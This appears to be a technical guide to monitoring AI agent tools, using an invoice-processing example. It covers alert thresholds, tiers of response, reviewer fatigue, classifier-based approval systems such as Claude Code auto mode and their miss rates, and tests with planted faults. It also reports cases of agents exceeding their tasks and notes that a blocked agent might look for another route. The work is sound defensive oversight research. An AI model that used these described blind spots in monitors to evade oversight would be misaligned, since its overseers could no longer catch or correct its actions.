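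Refused actions pose the opposite problem because they are so rare. Google describes a service that receives ten requests an hour and has a target of 99.9%. A single failure uses 13.9% of its monthly budget and triggers an immediate call to an engineer. (Google gives the burn rate as 1,000, but an hourly error rate of 10% is 100 times the permitted 0.1%.) If the invoice tool normally has two refusals a day and its monthly budget is 60, two refusals in an hour are enough to trigger the one-hour rule. Under the Poisson model used earlier, this would happen by chance at least twice a month. The daily limit described earlier is more sensible for such rare events.

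A company with little tool traffic can use two remedies that Google suggests for low-traffic services. It can add artificial requests, such as the accountants' test invoices, or combine several related tools into one error budget. Both can hide a fault, because successful test runs dilute the failures of real ones, and if one of ten equally busy tools sharing a budget fails completely, the combined error rate is only 10%.

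### Waiting before an alert

A persistence rule raises an alert only if the signal stays above its threshold for a set time, such as five minutes. This works very well against isolated noise. Suppose the monitor checks a signal every minute, and 1% of normal values are above the threshold. If the values are independent, alerting on each new crossing gives about 14 false alerts a day, while requiring five high values in a row gives almost none.

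Consecutive readings of a real signal are seldom independent. A long invoice that raises memory use in one minute will probably still be open in the next. If each high value has an 80% chance of being followed by another, the signal rises above the threshold about 2.9 times a day and stays there for at least five checks about 1.2 times a day. Requiring five high values in a row therefore removes only a little more than half of the false alerts.

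The delay can also be longer than the minimum the rule requires. Suppose that during a fault, each check has an independent 80% chance of exceeding the threshold. The first alert then takes an average of 1.25 minutes without the rule and about ten minutes with it, because each value below the threshold restarts the count. If the chance is only 50%, the average with the rule is about an hour.

In an example from Google, a service fails completely for five minutes out of every ten, but the alert rule requires ten consecutive minutes above the threshold. The alert never fires, although each failure uses nearly 12% of the monthly error budget. Google therefore advises against persistence rules for such alerts, except occasionally to filter out very brief noise. A rule that requires four high values out of five allows for one low value. If each check has an 80% chance of being high, a given group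 of five meets this rule 74% of the time, compared with 33% for a rule that requires all five.

How much harm waiting does depends on what the tool does in the meantime. With the faulty schedule, a five-minute wait allows about 42 extra runs and 167,000 tokens, which the company may find acceptable. If the tool made payments, the company could have to recover 42 of them after the same wait, so a persistence rule would be the wrong choice.

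## Acting on alerts and testing the monitor

The right response to an alert depends on how strong the evidence is and whether anyone can undo the tool's next action. If the invoice tool uses slightly more tokens than usual, recording the run in more detail may be enough. If it is about to send bank details to an outside service, the monitor has to block the request before people discuss it.

### Responses in order of severity

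| Response | Example for the invoice tool | Suitable evidence | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record | Keep the run's full arguments and results | A mildly unusual number | A little storage |
| Notify | Send an accountant a message | A number that is rare in normal runs | A few minutes of work |
| Slow down | Allow ten runs an hour | A sudden rise in calls or tokens | Late invoices |
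| Hold for approval | Wait for an accountant before a ledger entry | Doubt about an action that is hard to reverse | Delay, and one more request to read |
| Remove a permission | Stop ledger entries but let the tool read invoices | Repeated violations involving one permission | Part of the work stops |
| Isolate the tool | Cut off its access and keep its files as evidence | Signs that an attacker controls it | All its work stops |
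| Restore an earlier version | Return to last month's code | A fault that began with a release | Old faults come back |

RATION's instruction to reconsider a call is milder than a hold for approval, because the agent can simply propose the call again.

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends setting the strength of controls according to the stakes, how easily someone can reverse the action, and how much freedom the agent has. It classes payments, deletions and sent messages as irreversible. Work in a test environment is reversible, and actions through another company's service may or may not be.

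A Google demonstration uses several responses in one system. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026) describes a customer with a $149 order who tells a support agent to refund $10,000. A fixed rule can block that refund because it exceeds the limit, whatever the agent's reasons. The agent also writes code to calculate deductions, and a five-second timeout ends any code that runs too long. Stopping the code is fairly safe because it runs in a sandbox without network access. If someone later changes a refund directly in the database, an audit finds that the record no longer matches its signature, but by then it can only raise an alert.

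The last two responses in the table have limits. Restoring the invoice tool's old code doesn't correct the entries the new code made. Isolation also covers only the company's own systems and connections. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) warns that some failures between agents are beyond the control of any single organisation. If the currency converter belongs to another company, the bookkeeping team can cut the connection but can't repair the converter.

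### Why stopping needs a higher threshold than logging

The earlier cost rule applies to each step up in severity. A stronger response is worthwhile when the probability of failure is at least *F* / (*F* + *M*), where *F* is now the extra cost if the run is normal and *M* the extra saving if it has failed. The next table applies this to the invoice tool's token use, with invented costs, 10 failures in 100,000 runs and the same two distributions as before. A message to an accountant arrives after the ledger entry and saves €6,000 of the €10,000 loss. Stopping the run before the entry saves the other €4,000 as well.

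| Response | Extra cost if normal | Extra saving if failed | Lowest probability of failure | Token threshold | Failures above it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Record in full | €0.01 | €200 | 0.005% | 5,900 | 92% |
| Notify | €20 | €6,000 | 0.33% | 15,400 | 31% |
| Stop the run | €500 | €4,000 | 11% | 35,000 | 1.6% |

The company would interrupt about 22% of normal runs if it stopped every run that reached the recording threshold. If it recorded only runs above the stopping threshold, it would have full records of almost none of its failures.

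Token use alone is a poor reason to stop a run, since fewer than 2% of failures reach 35,000 tokens. The company would do better to act on a more specific sign, such as the tool reading the same page ten times.

### When a stop does damage

Suppose the ledger tool enters an invoice and then marks it as processed. If the monitor stops the run between these steps to prevent a bad entry, the invoice is already in the accounts but still looks new. The next run enters the invoice again, creating a duplicate.

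If both steps use the same database, the developers can join them in a transaction, so either both take effect or neither does. That doesn't work when one step is a ledger entry and the other is a payment through a bank. In that case, the company needs a second action that cancels the first, such as a reversing entry, but no such action exists for a sent email.

The safest time to stop a tool that processes invoices is between invoices. The monitor can block new runs immediately, let the tool finish its current invoice, and then stop it. It should interrupt an invoice partway through only when the next step would cause harm. If it does, the log has to show which steps took effect so that whoever restarts the tool doesn't repeat them.

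### What human reviewers can handle

A hold for approval is useful only if the reviewer can tell a bad action from a good one. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale*, argue that reviewers are already overloaded in computer security, where analysts get thousands of alerts a day, many of them false. Reviewing agents can also require expert knowledge, such as when a reviewer has to decide whether a bank agent's rejection of a new client was defensible or discriminatory. The paper's evidence that agents need faster oversight includes an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it.

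Codenotary, which sells a monitor for agents, said in June 2026 that it monitored more than 3 million interactions a day across its customers and flagged about 7% of them, or 210,000. Reviewing these at one minute each would take 3,500 hours a day, the work of more than 400 people. The company calls the flagged events "potentially unsafe or non-compliant" but doesn't say how many a person confirmed, so the 7% doesn't show how often agents misbehave.

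People also become less careful as requests pile up. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so a test with dangerous commands is better evidence of carelessness. Hyrax reports from Anthropic's results that testers stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%). They stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic built the classifier and ran the comparison, so an independent repeat would be stronger evidence.

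The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them. Hyrax infers that people read plans carefully and click through single requests. Users may also reject a safe plan because they want something different. Still, the accountants would probably pay more attention to one list of 20 proposed ledger entries than to 20 separate requests.

Srikumar and Nguyen propose monitoring each agent according to its risk, so that one that summarises meetings gets much less attention than one that checks loan applications. They argue that restricting agents in advance, which some people would prefer to closer monitoring, works only against failures somebody has predicted. Their own approach has the same weakness to some degree, because a company has to predict which agents are risky.

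### Models that sort alerts

A second model can review what a low-compute first check flags, so that fewer false alarms reach a person. Claude Code's auto mode uses two such stages to decide whether an action may go ahead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* presents it as a remedy for approval fatigue. The technology blog gu-log (2026) gives Anthropic's results for each stage, and BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives the miss rate for the two together.

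| | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---:|---:|
| False alarms, on 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, on 52 real cases where the agent exceeded its task | 6.6% | 17% |

If the second stage sees only what the first has flagged, it removes about 95% of the false alarms but also about 11% of the real ones. Any system of this kind reduces false alarms at the risk of missing more real failures, because the second stage can let a real failure through but can't recover one that the first stage missed. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Resilient Cyber reports that Anthropic itself warns that auto mode can't simply replace careful human review where a mistake could damage critical infrastructure.

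A harder test produced far worse results. It used 128 scenarios based on routine maintenance, such as deleting old files or restarting a service, and varied how precisely the user described the task and how much damage a mistake could do. As BestHub reports, auto mode missed 115 of 142 unsafe actions (81%) and blocked 22 of 111 safe ones (20%). This was partly because auto mode allows some kinds of action, such as edits inside the project folder, without sending them to the classifier, and 93 of the 253 actions were allowed this way. Even among the 160 actions the classifier reviewed, it missed 70% of the unsafe ones. Another model labelled the actions as safe or unsafe, with some human checking, and vague instructions leave room for disagreement about those labels.

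Counts of blocked actions in daily use can't show which test is more realistic. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that one customer's team found a blocked action in roughly 10% of its sessions, and takes this as a sign that the classifier is useful. But with a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call, a session of 26 calls has about a 10% chance of at least one false block even if the agent does nothing wrong.

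Other published results cover speed or diagnosis. Google Cloud says its security investigation agent processed over 5 million alerts in a year and cut a typical analysis from 30 minutes to 60 seconds. These figures don't measure how many alerts it judged correctly. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* reports that its AgentRx software was 23.6 percentage points more accurate than simpler prompting methods at finding where a failed run went wrong. AgentRx helps engineers after a failure but doesn't sort real alerts from false ones.

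Sources disagree about whether a model can find faults in a running system without a prior alert. On *DEVOPS-GYM*, a benchmark by Tang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), agents watched running programs for problems such as memory leaks and full disks, and the best agent succeeded on only 20.56% of the monitoring tasks. In *Agentic Monitoring*, Congdon (2026) reports a much better experience with a prototype and credits the newest models, but gives no figures. In his design, one agent writes a monitoring plan, ordinary software runs it, and a second agent investigates whatever the software flags. He found that this gave cleaner signals and used far fewer tokens than having an agent monitor everything.

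### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

Google offers a layered monitor of this kind to some of its cloud customers. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, reported in September that it was in private preview. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, it analyses an agent's OpenTelemetry records in three layers:

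1. Statistical and small machine-learning models scan the traffic for unusual sessions.
2. A second analysis examines the flagged sessions, decides whether each is a threat and explains why.
3. A third examines individual tool calls, their arguments and their history within the conversation.

Pogorelec describes an agent with a tool for listing stock. A user asks for 100 items at a time, and the agent calls the tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. No call fails or breaks a rule, but the pattern is unusual. The first layer can detect the pattern, but deciding whether the user had a good reason requires the kind of reasoning Google assigns to the second layer.

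The service works on copies of the records, so it doesn't slow the agent down, but it also can't hold a tool call until a check finishes. It reports each finding with a severity level and recommended actions. A company would still need a separate control to block a payment.

Google's overview gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or measured delay, and describes the speed only as "near real-time". A buyer therefore has to measure all three. Google plans to let customers write their own detectors and test them on past traffic, which would help reduce false alarms.

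The service only monitors agents that run on Google's platform, use Google's development kit for Python and record the full text of prompts and responses, with the records stored in the United States. For the invoice tool, those records would include suppliers' bank details. An agent that doesn't meet these conditions never appears in the list of agents available for monitoring, so the dashboard can show no problems even when that agent is failing.

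### Trial runs and planted faults

A new monitor should start without the power to stop anything. During a trial run, it receives real events and records how it would have responded, and the accountants check those decisions. Their checks show how many false alarms the monitor would raise per day on the company's own work, provided the trial includes a month-end. If the monitor would have wrongly stopped none of 1,000 normal runs, the true rate of false stops could still be as high as 0.3%. The trial also can't show how an agent would react to being blocked, such as whether it would look for another route.

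Real failures may be too rare to appear in the trial, so the company has to plant some. It has to give each planted fault a hidden label to keep it out of the baseline, and use copies of the ledger and folders so that the fault does no harm.

| Fault | How to plant it | Signal that should catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory leak | Take two months of real memory records and add growth of 1% a day | Slope test |
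| Changed schema | Connect a test converter that declares an extra field | Schema hash, before the next call |
| Forbidden write | Have a test copy of the tool save a file in a copy of the invoice folder | Operating-system record, at the write |
| Bad pair of tools | Put invented bank details in an invoice and copy them into an exchange-rate request | Data label, before the request leaves |

Altering real records keeps their normal variation and lets the company test two months of slow growth in a few minutes. It doesn't test whether the recorder works, so the company should also run a copy of the tool with a real leak.

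The company should report the detection rate and the delay for each kind of fault. Twenty trials give only a rough estimate, since if the monitor catches 16 of 20 faults, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. Repeating an identical fault 20 times provides even less information, so the company should vary the fault's size and timing.

A test of the monitor should continue until somebody has acted on the alert. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* recommends that AI companies report what share of their models' output they monitor, what share of planted attacks the monitor sends to people, what share of those the reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes. Multiplying the first three gives the share of attacks that the whole process catches. If a monitor covers 90% of the activity and flags 80% of the attacks in that activity, and reviewers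 escalate 70% of those flags, the process catches only about half of all attacks.

In *SoK*, Dehghantanha (2026) adds "time-to-contain" to the list of measures. The company could measure it from the start of a planted fault until the tool can do no more damage, which would include the time an alert spends unread. A rehearsal also shows whether stopping the tool leaves a ledger entry half-finished.

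### Why results on planted faults may not carry over

People tend to plant faults that they know how to detect, and realistic faults take effort to create. Tang and colleagues needed more than ten hours of expert work to reproduce a single monitoring or build problem from a real project, and 29 of their 34 monitoring tasks use synthetic faults. When they asked coding agents to help, the agents tended to substitute errors that were easier to trigger. A company that has an agent write its test faults should therefore check that each fault matches its request.

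Auto mode's miss rate depends heavily on the choice of test cases. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic cases but 17% of the 52 real ones, a gap unlikely to be due to chance alone. But constructed cases aren't always easier. It missed 81% of the unsafe actions in the maintenance scenarios, which were also constructed.

The detection rate also depends on the mix of faults. If a monitor catches every forbidden write and half of all leaks, a test with equal numbers of each gives a detection rate of 75%. If nine out of ten real faults are leaks, the rate in use is 55%. Reporting each kind separately is safer, as is replaying the company's own past failures where it has records, though neither step covers kinds of fault nobody has thought of.

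### How reviewed alerts bias the next threshold

After a few months, the company will want to adjust its thresholds using the alerts its accountants have reviewed. Those alerts are a biased sample of the tool's runs, because nobody reviewed the runs that raised no alert.

Suppose the invoice tool's alert threshold is 13,700 tokens, which catches about 40% of failures. The accountants then know only about failures that used more than 13,700 tokens. The median among these is about 18,400 tokens, compared with 12,000 for all failures. If the company considers raising the threshold to 16,000, it would estimate from its records that the tool would still catch 72% of failures, when it would actually catch 28%. Each increase also keeps more failures out of the records, which leaves less evidence against raising the threshold again.

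Reviewing some runs that raised no alert can reveal missed failures, but failures are so rare that a random sample finds few. In the example, the accountants would have to check about 16,000 such runs to find one failure. Among runs between 8,000 and 13,700 tokens, they would have to check about 1,900, which is still a lot of work. They should record how they chose each run so that they can weight the sampled runs correctly when they estimate the detection rate.

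Failures found without the monitor are useful for testing it because they don't depend on it, and there may be many of them. In a survey by Monte Carlo, a company that sells monitoring software, people who build agents were more likely to learn of a problem from a customer's complaint (52%) or from manual work (42%) than from automated detection. These sources are also biased, towards faults that people notice. OpenAI's monitor, for example, flags every record that employees had flagged independently, but GovAI points out that this result means little if employees catch only obvious cases.

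A tired reviewer may also record a real failure as a false alarm, which makes the threshold look too low. When the monitor stops a run, the records don't show whether the run would have failed, but the company can repeat some stopped runs on a copy of the ledger to find out.

### Checking that the monitor still receives events

A monitor that has lost its connection raises no alerts, which looks the same as a day without problems. A working monitor may also miss problems because the records it needs were never generated. In another report, *The Observability Gap in AI Agents*, Partnership on AI found that the software that companies use to build agents doesn't consistently generate these records.

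The simplest way to check the monitor is to plant a test event on a schedule. Every ten minutes, a test copy of the invoice tool could attempt a forbidden write, and a separate program would call an engineer if the matching alert failed to arrive. That program has to run outside the monitor, or the same crash could stop both. Watching for gaps in real events is less reliable because invoices arrive in batches, so an hour without any runs may be normal. If the tool instead averaged six runs an hour at random times, the probability of a silent hour would be only 0.25%.

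A planted event proves only that one route works. To check that every event arrives, the company can compare the monitor's counts with independent records. If the ledger has 300 new entries from the invoice tool and the monitor recorded only 260, the monitor missed 40. The company should also count empty fields, because renaming a token field can leave it empty in the monitor's records without changing the number of events.

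Some monitoring products now include metrics on their own operation. In August 2026, Google Cloud (2026) added metrics for a policy engine that checks agents' actions, including the number of checks, the time they take and the split between allowed and denied actions. If the number of checks falls to zero while tool calls continue, the engine is no longer receiving input. If it suddenly allows every action, its rules may have failed to load.

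The company also has to decide in advance what the tool may do while the monitor is down. The invoice tool can keep reading files, because the accountants can check that work later, but it should not make ledger entries until the monitor is running again.
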